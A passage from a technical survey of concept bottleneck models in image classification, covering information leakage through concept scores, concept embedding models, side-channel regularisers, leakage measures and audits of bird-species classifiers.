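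Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested whether spare units prevent leakage. Their synthetic data had three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the label was 1 if at least two were present. One model had units for two of the concepts and an unnamed unit that could learn the third. Across runs, the unnamed unit predicted the third concept with an average AUC of 0.4 and a spread of 0.4, and it sometimes also carried information about the two named concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that spare units do not prevent leakage.

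The AUC is limited evidence of whether an unnamed unit learned the concept, because the unit could be high either when the concept is present or when it is absent. A unit that encodes the concept perfectly but in reverse has an AUC of 0. The large spread across runs suggests that the unit learned the concept in some of them, perhaps in reverse.

Another result from the same experiment gives a better reason for doubt. A model with only the two named units and no spare predicted the label with an AUC of 0.999. The true values of those two concepts allow an AUC of only 0.875, so the soft concept values must also have carried information about the third concept. If the named units can encode the missing concept, encoding it in a spare unit would do little to improve label prediction.

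### How a concept embedding model works

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the CEM so that the extra information would stay attached to named concepts. The model makes a prediction in five steps:

1. An image network turns the photograph into a list of features $h$.
2. For each concept $i$, two small layers turn $h$ into two vectors of $m$ numbers. One vector, $\hat c_i^{+}$, stands for the concept being present, and the other, $\hat c_i^{-}$, for its being absent.
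3. A scoring function, which all concepts share, computes the probability that the concept is present from both vectors: $\hat p_i=\sigma\big(W_s[\hat c_i^{+},\hat c_i^{-}]+b_s\big)$.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to that probability:

$$\hat c_i=\hat c_i^{-}+\hat p_i\big(\hat c_i^{+}-\hat c_i^{-}\big).$$

5. A linear layer predicts the label from all the mixed vectors together.

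Suppose $m=2$ and the vectors for "curved beak" are $(0.8,-0.2)$ for present and $(-0.4,0.6)$ for absent. If the probability is 0.9, the mixed vector is $(0.68,-0.12)$. Another bird with the same probability may have different present and absent vectors, because both depend on the photograph. The label predictor can therefore get more information about the bird from the mixed vector than from the probability alone. With 112 bird concepts and $m=16$, the predictor receives 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

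Training minimises the same kind of weighted sum as joint training of an ordinary CBM, $L_Y+\lambda L_C$, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities $\hat p_i$. It also randomly replaces some predicted probabilities with true concept values to prepare the model for interventions.

### CEM's accuracy on five tasks

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the CEM with jointly trained hard and soft CBMs, a hybrid, and a black box. The hybrid had as many units as the CEM, and the black box was the hybrid without its concept loss. All the models used a linear label predictor.

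Three of the tasks used synthetic data. One was the XOR task from the theory section. In Trigonometric, the concepts are the signs of three hidden numbers, and the label is whether the first two have a positive sum. In Dot, two vectors point in random directions. Each concept is which side of a fixed line one of the vectors lies on, and the label is whether the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees. The other two tasks were CUB with all 112 concepts and the 256-class CelebA task with six concepts.

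| Task accuracy (%) | Black box | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Trigonometric | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| CUB | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| CelebA | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Concept accuracy was similar across the concept models on each task, so the differences in task accuracy came with little or no increase in concept error. According to the paper's text, the CEM's largest gain over the hard and soft CBMs was 45 points, on Dot, and its gain over the black box on CelebA was 5 points. Based on the figures in the paper's table, these gains were 49 and 3.8 points.

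The CEM's gains have several causes. On XOR, the concepts fully determine the label, but a linear label predictor can't compute it from them. On Trigonometric, the signs of the first two numbers determine the label only when they agree, which happens half the time. A model given the true hard concepts must guess the rest, so it would average 75% accuracy, and the hard CBM came close to this. The soft CBM matched the black box because its concept values also encoded how large the numbers were.

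Dot has both obstacles. Two arrows on the same side of the line have a 75% chance of being less than 90 degrees apart, and two on opposite sides have a 25% chance. A flexible label predictor could therefore reach 75% accuracy from the true concepts, but a linear one has the same difficulty as on XOR. A better label predictor could thus close more than half of the 49-point gap using only the concepts.

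On CelebA, the hybrid was almost as accurate as the CEM. The black box is the same network as the hybrid but without the concept loss, so the hybrid's 3.4-point lead over it must come from the concept labels. The labels probably helped because the task had only about 66 photographs per class. This result is stronger evidence for the value of concept labels than for the value of vectors.

On CUB, the CEM beat the black box by 3.7 points, but this black box was nine points less accurate than the one Koh and colleagues trained on the same birds. The hybrid's result on CUB is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 78%. In another experiment with only 28 bird concepts, the hybrid and the CEM had nearly the same task accuracy (77.2% and 76.8%) and concept accuracy (95.3% and 95.5%).

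The vectors can be short. Accuracy levelled off at about 8 to 16 numbers per concept, and even with two numbers the CEM was less than 1.5 points behind a black-box model of the same size on the bird data. Each pass through the training data took less than 10% longer than for an ordinary CBM.

### The concept alignment score

Since the hybrid and the CEM have similar errors, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues needed another measure to compare their interpretability. Their concept alignment score tests whether images with similar representations of a concept also have the same label for it. It sorts the test images into $\rho$ clusters by their representation of concept $i$, then calculates how far the clusters separate images with the concept from images without it:

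$$h_i(\rho)=1-\frac{H(C_i\mid \Pi_i)}{H(C_i)}.$$

Here $C_i$ is the true concept label, $\Pi_i$ is the cluster an image belongs to, and $H$ is entropy. The final score is the average over all concepts and many values of $\rho$, from 2 to the number of test images.

For example, suppose half of 100 birds have white wings and the images fall into two clusters of 50. If one cluster contains 45 white-winged birds and the other contains 5, 0.47 of the original 1 bit of entropy remains, so $h$ is 0.53, compared with 1 for perfect clusters.

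| Alignment score (%) | Black box | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | Hybrid | CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 79.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Trigonometric | 63.0 | 85.8 | 97.8 | 73.8 | 97.6 |
| Dot | 57.3 | 93.4 | 87.9 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| CUB | 82.1 | 81.2 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | 71.7 | 74.5 | 75.6 | 77.5 | 79.5 |

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues conclude that the CEM is the first concept-based model without a trade-off between task accuracy, interpretable concepts and effective interventions. In these two tables, it combines high task accuracy with high alignment more consistently than the other models, but the alignment score is weak evidence that its concepts are interpretable.

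Even an uninformative representation scores well above zero, because a cluster with only one image is always pure. I calculate from the formula that a representation unrelated to a balanced concept would score about 50% if the clusters were equal in size. The black box's 57% on Dot is therefore only slightly above that baseline.

On CUB, the black box scored higher than both ordinary CBMs, although it was trained without concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because some bird concepts occur in only a few species, so a network that groups birds by species also groups them by concept. If so, the score on CUB partly measures how well a model recognises species.

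The comparison also puts the hybrid at a disadvantage. Its unnamed units belong to no particular concept, so the calculation includes all of them in every concept's representation. On CUB, each representation therefore contains 1,680 unnamed numbers and only one that represents the concept. Even a perfect concept unit could have little influence on the clusters.

The alignment score rises when a vector contains its concept but does not fall when the vector also contains other information. Among the CEM's vectors for "white wings", a bird's nearest neighbours tended to be of the same species. Such a vector has good alignment, but the label predictor can also use it to identify the bird's species.

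### Missing concepts and badly predicted ones

In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) shortened the concept lists of two datasets to see when extra information helps. Their model adds 20 unnamed yes-or-no units to the concepts and learns which of these units and concepts tend to vary together. They also trained a linear predictor on the true concepts.

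| Task accuracy (%) | CUB, 112 concepts | CUB, 22 concepts | AwA2, 85 concepts | AwA2, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.6 | 64.8 | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| Linear predictor on true concepts | 100 | 84.9 | 100 | 76.2 |
| Hard CBM | 69.6 | 47.9 | 92.3 | 68.2 |
| CEM | 70.5 | 64.8 | 92.6 | 91.9 |
| Model with 20 unnamed units | 71.8 | 68.2 | 92.8 | 91.8 |

The extra information raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points over the hard CBM when the lists were short, but made little difference when they were full. Concept error did not reflect this gain, since the concept AUC of these models differed by at most 0.5 points on each dataset.

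The two short concept lists seem to reduce accuracy for different reasons. The nine animal concepts contain too little information, because even their true values gave only 76.2% accuracy, well below the black box. The true values of the 22 bird concepts gave 84.9%, 20 points above the black box, so the hard CBM's low score on the birds must come mainly from mistakes in predicting the concepts. A list of 22 concepts has less redundancy than one of 112 to compensate for these mistakes. The extra units probably help on the birds by compensating for bad predictions as well as missing concepts.

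(The black box uses no concepts, yet its accuracy differs by four points between the two bird columns. Differences of that size between models could come from the training setup.)

Espinosa Zarlenga, the CEM's lead author, argues from results like these that some leakage is desirable. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The extra part of the representation, $R$, must supply what the concepts lack:

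$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C).$$

Information about each concept must also stay in the part of the representation that an intervention changes. An additional loss encourages this by penalising wrong labels when the model receives the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga used this loss to train the hybrid from the theory section, a 22-concept bird model with a side channel of 500 unnamed units. Its concept AUC was 93.7%, compared with 93.9% for the independent CBM, which it beat by 26 points on the task. Of the five largest weights for each species, the hybrid and the independent CBM shared 4.3 on average, almost as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds (4.5). A hybrid trained without the additional loss shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

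He takes this as a sign that the hybrid uses concepts in much the same way as the independent CBM. It is good evidence that the same concepts matter in both models. But 500 smaller weights can together outweigh the top five, and the 26-point gain suggests that they often do. A measure of how much predictions depend on the side channel therefore has to include the whole channel.

### Interpretable representations and interpretable functions

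*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* objects to all side channels, arguing that part of the prediction no longer depends on concepts people can understand. Debot and Marra treat this as a matter of degree.

As in the theory section, they call a model *functionally interpretable* if people can read its label predictor, and a prediction *representation-interpretable* if it depends only on the named concepts. Suppose a linear layer gives all its weight to one unnamed unit that already contains the label. People can follow the calculation, but it doesn't explain the prediction because nobody knows how the unit got its value. With a large neural network that uses only the named concepts, people know what the prediction depends on but can't follow the calculation.

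To measure representation interpretability, Debot and Marra run each model in two modes. Let $z$ be the content of the side channel. In default mode, it depends on the image:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c,z}p(c\mid x)\,p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid c,z).$$

In bottleneck mode, $p(z)$ replaces $p(z\mid x)$, so the side channel has the same distribution for every image and only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. When the side channel is a vector, $p(z)$ can be its average over the training images. This framework also covers the CEM, whose side channel is the two vectors for each concept.

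The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images that get the same label in both modes:

$$\text{SIS}=P\big(\hat y_{\text{default}}=\hat y_{\text{bottleneck}}\big).$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 portraits as young or not and gets 850 right. Cutting off its side channel changes 120 labels, 90 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The other 880 labels stay the same, so the SIS is 88%. Accuracy falls only from 85% to 79%, so the loss of accuracy understates how many predictions depended on the side channel.

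An older measure, the completeness score, compares how much information the concepts give about the label with how much the concepts and image give together. Debot and Marra point out that this score can be perfect even if a linear layer ignores the concepts, as long as the side channel contains only information that is also in the concepts. The SIS would be low in that case, because it measures what the model uses.

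The SIS can be misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 80% of portraits show young people, a model that relies entirely on its side channel might predict "young" every time in bottleneck mode and still score about 80%. The score should therefore be compared with the result of always predicting the most common label. Debot and Marra use a stricter version of the SIS for MNIST-Addition, where the labels are very unbalanced, but the ordinary version for CelebA.

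The estimate is also less precise than they suggest. They give the example of an SIS of 60% on 1,000 test images, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 62%. The inequality they use, Hoeffding's, gives a margin of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times1000}}\approx0.043,$$

so the interval should run from about 56% to 64%. A margin of two points would require about 4,600 images.

### Training a model to need its side channel less

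Debot and Marra also turn the comparison between modes into a regulariser. In outline, the training loss becomes

$$L=L_Y+\lambda L_C+\gamma\,D\big(p_{\text{default}}(y),\,p_{\text{bottleneck}}(y)\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are. With $\gamma=0$, the model can use its side channel freely. As $\gamma$ grows, the model has to make predictions that it could also make from the concepts alone. Instead of using the average side channel, the regularised models learn a fixed one for bottleneck mode.

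They tested five kinds of model with 13 penalty strengths and plotted accuracy against SIS. On CelebA, the labels were "male", "young" and "attractive", and the other attributes served as an incomplete set of concepts. Without the penalty, the most accurate models relied heavily on their side channels. Adding the penalty produced a range of models with higher SIS but lower accuracy. Each curve shows only the best settings for one random seed, and the appendix has the curves for two more seeds.

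On MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are complete, a model with a flexible label predictor does not need a side channel. The CEM and a hybrid with a neural-network label predictor still used theirs when trained for accuracy alone, but with the penalty they could be accurate while hardly using the side channel. Their low SIS without the penalty therefore did not reflect a conflict between accuracy and interpretability. Label loss alone does not favor concepts over another source of the same information. For models with a linear label predictor, accuracy and interpretability did conflict, as the theory section described.

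The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly, even when the concepts were incomplete. The most accurate linear model on CelebA reached 84.75% with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units in the unpenalised model, but to concepts such as gray hair in the penalised one. Weights are only a rough guide to influence, because a side-channel unit can take much larger values than a concept that is always 0 or 1, but the shift is in the direction expected if the penalty worked.

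A simpler method is dropout, which switches off the side channel at random during training so that the label predictor learns to predict without it. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* uses dropout and measures its effect with concept channel importance, the concepts' share of the contribution that concepts and side channel together make to predictive performance. This share was too low with almost no dropout. Even with dropout close to 100%, the model matched a black box on datasets with incomplete concepts, so the side channel was still supplying information the concepts lacked.

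Debot and Marra found that dropout raised the SIS of a hybrid on CelebA only as far as it could without reducing accuracy. Their penalty raised it further. This is unsurprising, since the penalty targets the SIS directly, while dropout only trains the model to work without the side channel.

### Separating the side channel from the concepts

Another approach lets the model use its side channel but tries to keep concept information out of it. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to do this. One whitens the concepts and side channel together, which removes correlations among all their units. Another penalises only the correlations between the concepts and the side channel.

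Both methods can miss nonlinear dependence. Suppose a side-channel unit is 0 when the beak is straight and randomly +1 or −1 when it is curved. The unit is uncorrelated with "curved beak" but reveals it exactly. The third method therefore penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the concepts and the side channel, which is zero only if they are independent. A second network learns to predict the side channel from the concepts, and the penalty grows when its predictions fit the side channel of the same image better than that of a random image.

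The label predictor learned from true concepts, so it could not exploit leakage within the concept values. On CIFAR-100, the concepts were the dataset's 20 broader categories, each containing five of its 100 classes, so the category alone allows an accuracy of only 20%. Each cell below gives, in order, the ordinary task accuracy, the accuracy with another image's concepts, and the accuracy with a random side channel, all in per cent.

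| Model | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No side channel | 11 / 1 / – | 75 / 2 / – | 69 / 39 / – |
| Side channel, no separation | 60 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 75 / 4 | 72 / 67 / 46 |
| Whitening | 60 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 60 / 22 | 71 / 38 / 56 |
| Correlation penalty | 60 / 59 / 2 | 79 / 61 / 16 | 72 / 56 / 57 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 60 / 8 / 11 | 76 / 19 / 44 | 67 / 40 / 66 |

Without separation, the CIFAR-100 model was almost as accurate with the wrong concepts as with the concepts it predicted, so the concepts hardly affected its labels. Removing correlations did not change this, but the mutual-information penalty did, without reducing accuracy. The side channel could still learn which of the five classes in a category an image belonged to without repeating the category itself.

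On the other two datasets, the same penalty lowered accuracy by 3 and 5 points. The concepts in these datasets are complete or nearly complete, so almost everything useful in the side channel overlaps with them. A fully independent side channel would have little or nothing to add, and the penalised models ended up close to the models with no side channel. Without the penalty, the side channel probably helped by giving the label predictor a second estimate of the same information.

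Debot and Marra argue that this kind of separation can reduce accuracy even when interpretability doesn't require it. They describe a model that stores a set of logical rules and uses its side channel only to choose one for each image. If the concepts are complete, the choice has to depend on information that the concepts also contain, so making the side channel independent of them would make the model choose rules at random. Yet many of the model's predictions might already be the same whether it used one rule or all of them, and those predictions would count as representation-interpretable without any separation.

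They add that separation isn't enough either, because an independent side channel can still determine the label. On CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy with the mutual-information penalty fell from 60% to 11% when Zabounidis and colleagues randomised the side channel, so at least 49% of the predicted labels must have changed. This well-separated model could therefore score no higher than 51% on a measure like the SIS.

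## Audits: how a model can score well on both errors without relying on its concepts

Even without a side channel, a CBM can pass extra information to the label predictor, hidden in the exact values of its concept scores, while task error and concept error both stay low. Several research groups have therefore examined trained models directly to find out what information the concept scores contain and which parts of an image affect those scores.

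### How two scores can encode a label

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, explain leakage with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the true concepts cannot separate them. But suppose the concept predictor learns to output these (invented) probabilities:

| Image | "Fur" | "Tail" | After rounding |
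|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1, 1 |
| Dog | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1, 1 |

Every rounded concept is correct, so concept error is zero. Task error is zero too, because the label predictor only has to check which score is higher.

The concept loss does little to prevent this. It is $-\ln 0.99-\ln 0.97\approx 0.0405$ for each image in the table, and would be 0.0404 if both probabilities were 0.98. Encoding the animal in the scores therefore adds only 0.0001 to the concept loss, but it can reduce the label loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing, almost to zero. In joint training, the concept weight $\lambda$ would have to be several thousand to outweigh that gain.

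Leakage also interferes with interventions. Suppose someone sees the cat's tail and sets "tail" to 1. The correction is accurate, but it raises the tail score above the fur score, so the model changes its answer to "dog".

### The first demonstrations

Two 2021 papers showed that trained models can score well on both errors without relying on their concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee X-ray models with only one of the usual ten concepts. They compared each model with an "oracle", which predicts arthritis severity from the true value of the same concept. The table gives the task RMSE.

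| Model | One concept, average | One concept, range | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.47 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.64 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.68 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Oracle | 0.69 | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model predicted severity almost as well from one concept unit as from ten. The best single unit had an error of 0.44, the same as Koh and colleagues' black box. Predicting severity from the true value of that unit's concept gave an error of 0.80, so the unit must have encoded much more about severity than the concept it was named for. Each unit may leak less in a normal model, where the label loss acts on all ten units instead of one.

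Margeloiu and colleagues blame joint training and consider the sequential models similar to the oracle. But the sequential models had lower error than the oracle for nine of the ten concepts, by up to 0.09.

Mahinpei and colleagues showed that leakage does not require joint training. Their task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They removed every four and five from the data, so both concepts were always absent and could not help predict the label. They trained the concept predictor first, without any information about the task, then trained a label predictor on its probabilities. The label predictor reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

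This works because a concept probability depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits look more like a four than others, so the probability carries information about the image even when the answer is always "no". In this experiment, the "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd from even digits 86% of the time.

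The amount of leakage can depend on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of their experiments, the inputs were points on a plane and the concepts were three groups of points. A classifier given each point's true group reached 74.5% accuracy. One given the predicted group scores reached 95.9% if the scores were unbounded and 89.5% if a sigmoid limited them to between 0 and 1. A model without concepts reached 99.3%. Someone who saw only the 95.9% and the 99.3% might wrongly conclude that the groups explain almost the whole task.

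Missing concepts make leakage worse. In the three-concept task from the last section, the model with only two named concepts still predicted the label almost perfectly. Each of its two units predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, although the three concepts were independent. When the model had all three concepts, the units still predicted one another's concepts with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67, while units without leakage would score 0.5. The two-concept model's accuracy stayed above 90% at concept weights up to 0.1, although the true concepts allow only 75%. It dropped significantly at higher weights.

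Concept whitening did not solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was below 4, with "is a 1" and "is a 2" as named axes. The axes passed the usual purity checks, but a classifier could still predict each of the concepts "is a 1", "is a 2" and "is a 3" from any single axis. Whitening leaves nonlinear dependence in place. The checks also reduce each axis to one number per image, while the rest of the network receives a whole map of activations.

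### When one concept stands in for another

A model can also predict a concept accurately by detecting a different one that usually occurs alongside it. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) edited the bill out of a bird photograph. Their model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence, and two of the three predictions persisted after they removed the whole head.

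For a broader test, they took pairs of bird concepts and split the test images into those where both concepts had the same value and those where only one was present. For strongly correlated pairs, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two. These images are rare, so they have little effect on average concept error.

Heidemann and colleagues then generated 10,000 images of solid shapes in which two shapes always appeared together, and tested the models on images where they did not. The results depended on the pair:

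| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Cube and cone | 45.1% | 99.8% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

If each shape is in half of the test images, independently of the other, a model that detects only the torus will be right about the icosphere 50% of the time. A model that predicts both shapes whenever it detects either will be right about each 75% of the time. The first two rows look like the first strategy and the last row like the second. Accuracy also fell on concepts outside the pair. It was about 81% on cylinders when cubes and cones always appeared together.

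With the full training set, accuracy on the icosphere fell only when its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9, but with fewer images it fell at weaker correlations. This is a concern for the bird dataset, which has only about 24 training images per species and at least 119 pairs of concepts with a correlation above 0.6. Heidemann and colleagues report promising first results from training a separate network for each concept and giving more weight to images that contain only one concept of a correlated pair.

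### Hard concepts as a remedy

If leakage occurs through the exact values of soft scores, an obvious remedy is to pass only 0s and 1s to the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues describe a hard CBM that uses independent training. To classify an image, the model draws many sets of 0s and 1s from its predicted probabilities and averages the resulting label predictions. The probabilities still affect that average, but the label predictor hasn't learned to treat a slightly higher "fur" score as a sign of a cat, because it was trained only on true concepts.

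*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) compared soft scores with hard concepts on synthetic data whose concepts were useless for predicting the label. Soft scores still gave high accuracy. With hard concepts, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

Using hard concepts can greatly reduce accuracy, as the concept embedding experiments in the last section showed. Havasi and colleagues trace such losses to two causes. One is an incomplete concept list, which soft scores can make up for through leakage.

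The other is that the model predicts each concept separately. Suppose an image is blurred, and the animal is equally likely to have fur or scales. A model that samples the two concepts independently will predict both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time. The label predictor was never trained on such combinations. With soft scores, it can learn what two probabilities of 0.5 usually mean.

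Their solution for the second cause is to predict the concepts in order, each one depending on those before it:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}p(c_j\mid x,c_1,\dots,c_{j-1}).$$

Once the model has sampled "fur", it can set the probability of "scales" to zero. When the concept list is incomplete, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of unnamed yes-or-no units and a small network that estimates those units from the concepts alone. A user who wants a prediction based only on named concepts can use the estimates in place of the side channel's values. Havasi and colleagues report that hard models with these changes were competitive with leaking soft models on the task and had much better concept accuracy and accuracy after interventions. The side channel has the drawbacks described in the last section, though Espinosa Zarlenga would count some extra information as benign.

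A model can predict labels accurately from hard concepts even if those concepts are not meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 along random planes and treated the side of each plane an image fell on as a concept. With 100 such concepts, a label predictor distinguished odd digits from even ones with 78% accuracy using hard values and 92% using soft ones. The 78% accuracy does not come from leakage in the strict sense, because each hard value describes only its own plane.

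### Measures of leakage

Researchers have proposed several ways to put a number on leakage. In 2023, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues introduced the *oracle impurity score*, which tests whether a unit predicts concepts other than its own. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUC of a small classifier that predicts concept $j$ from unit $i$, and let $O_{ij}$ be the AUC of one that predicts concept $j$ from the true value of concept $i$. With $k$ concepts, the score is

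$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(A_{ij}-O_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

Subtracting $O_{ij}$ accounts for real correlations between concepts. The score is 0 if the units predict the concepts exactly as well as the true values do, and 1 if every AUC differs by the maximum of 0.5.

The score ignores any information a unit carries about unlisted concepts. The AUCs that Mahinpei and colleagues published for their three-concept task give a rough score of 0.25 for the model with all three concepts and 0.22 for the model with only two. The two-concept model gets the better score, although it was the one that relied on leakage to predict the label.

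The related *niche impurity score* looks at groups of units. A concept's niche consists of the units whose association with it is stronger than a threshold $\beta$. A classifier then tries to predict the concept from all the units outside the niche. If $N_j(\beta)$ is its AUC, the score is

$$\text{NIS}=\int_0^1\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}N_j(\beta)\,d\beta.$$

The score would be 0.5 if the concepts were independent and each were represented only by its own unit. A higher score means that information about a concept is spread over units meant to represent something else.

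*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses information theory to separate leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. *Concepts-task leakage* is the extra information that a unit has about the label, and *interconcept leakage* is the extra information it has about another concept. Leaving out details such as normalisation, the idea is to compare each predicted concept with its true value:

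$$I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(\hat c_i;c_j)-I(c_i;c_j).$$

In the cat and dog example, the true value of "fur" is always 1, so it can't be used to distinguish cats from dogs. The predicted value is 0.99 for cats and 0.97 for dogs, so it can be used to distinguish them perfectly. If cats and dogs are equally common, concepts-task leakage is therefore 1 bit.

A measure that examines one unit at a time can miss information found only in a combination of units. Suppose the scores for "fur" and "tail" both vary widely from image to image, but "fur" is always slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. Comparing the two scores would then separate cats from dogs perfectly, even though either score alone would be almost useless.

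Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by considering all the units at once. They measure

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c),$$

which is how much the predicted concepts reduce uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows the true ones. In the three-concept task with one concept missing, the two known concepts settle the label for half of the inputs and leave it evenly balanced for the rest, so $H(y\mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. The model that predicted the label almost perfectly must have leaked nearly all of that.

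Makonnen and colleagues estimated the two entropies by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together. They tested the method on synthetic data with 30 levels of leakage. The estimates fell as leakage fell in nearly all settings, most reliably with boosted decision trees. A few estimates were below zero, although the true quantity cannot be negative, so a small value from a small dataset is unreliable.

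### Models with the same errors and different behaviour

A leakage measure is useful only if it predicts something about how a model behaves. The usual check is to replace all the predicted concepts with their true values and measure label accuracy. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this accuracy "full intervention performance" and treats a high value as a sign that a model uses its concepts roughly as people understand them.

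*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* compares two models trained on Shapes3D that task error and concept error cannot distinguish, since both models have a task accuracy and a concept accuracy of 1.000. After full intervention, one model keeps its task accuracy, while the other's falls by 0.674 to 0.326. Because every rounded concept was already correct, the intervention only removed differences between soft scores, and the second model's predictions depended on those differences.

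The paper reports that its two leakage measures strongly predict how models respond to interventions, more reliably than earlier measures do. It also reports substantial leakage in concept embedding models regardless of their settings.

However, a drop after full intervention can have causes other than leakage. A label predictor trained only on scores between 0.1 and 0.9 may do badly with exact 0s and 1s, even if the scores contained no extra information. The test can also miss leakage, because a model may use extra information and still predict well without it.

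Some of these tests are uninformative on the standard bird dataset. Each species has a unique concept list, so $H(y\mid c)$ is zero, and the measure by Makonnen and colleagues would be zero for every model. *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* points out that good accuracy after full intervention is also easy to achieve, because the relationship between concepts and species is trivial.

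### What the bird annotations can support

Saralajew and colleagues audited concept models on this dataset to find out where their accuracy comes from. They first compared the class-level labels used for training with the original per-image annotations and found that the two agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Nearly two thirds of the disagreements involve an attribute that the annotator saw but the class-level label marks as absent, such as plumage found only in a minority of a species. The rest mostly involve typical attributes that a particular photograph does not show, such as the colour of hidden legs. Keeping only the annotations that crowdworkers marked as definite raises the agreement to just 84%.

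A model that labeled each photograph as the annotators did would therefore have a concept error of about 18% against the class-level labels. Published models often have errors of 3% to 5%. To reach this, they must predict attributes typical of a species even when the photograph does not show them, so they must use cues to the species.

The 18% estimate of the problem is somewhat too high because it includes crowdworkers' mistakes. A concept embedding model trained on the per-image annotations matched those annotations 80% of the time and the class-level labels 84% of the time. The difference could be because training averaged out some individual mistakes, though the model may also have used cues to the species. Either way, 84% is well below the 95% that the same kind of model reaches when trained on class-level labels.

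The per-image annotations also contain far too little information to explain the models' task accuracy. The best of three kinds of classifier reached only the 37.5% mentioned earlier when given these annotations directly, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Saralajew and colleagues stress that 37.5% is a reference value and not a strict ceiling. The annotations are noisy, and a network can detect gradations, such as a faint tinge of red, that a yes-or-no label leaves out.

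### Probing trained bird models

Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of the extra accuracy by training joint CBMs and concept embedding models (CEMs), then fitting linear probes that predict the species from the concept scores alone. If a probe does much worse than the model, the model is probably using information that the scores do not show.

| Species accuracy (%) | Model itself | Probe on soft scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on CEM's vectors |
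|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| CBM, class-level labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | – |
| CEM, per-image labels | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |
| CBM, per-image labels | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | – |

With per-image labels, the CEM was 15 points more accurate than the probe on its scores, but a probe on its vectors matched the CEM. The vectors therefore contained information about the species that a person reading the scores would not see. Rounding the scores lowered the probe's accuracy by another 13 points, to 38.8%, which is close to the 37.5% from the true annotations, so the unrounded scores also contained information beyond "present" or "absent".

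The gap for the CEM with class-level labels is only 7 points, and this figure is less certain. An ordinary CBM also had a gap of 3.6 points, even though it has no path around its concept scores. That gap probably comes from differences between fitting a probe afterwards and training a label predictor jointly, and these differences could also explain part of the CEM's gap.

With class-level labels, rounding made almost no difference to either model. Both could still have had leakage, because rounded scores can identify a species by its unique list. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the CEM's scores and chose the species with the closest list, they were right 70.5% of the time.

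### How species information enters the scores

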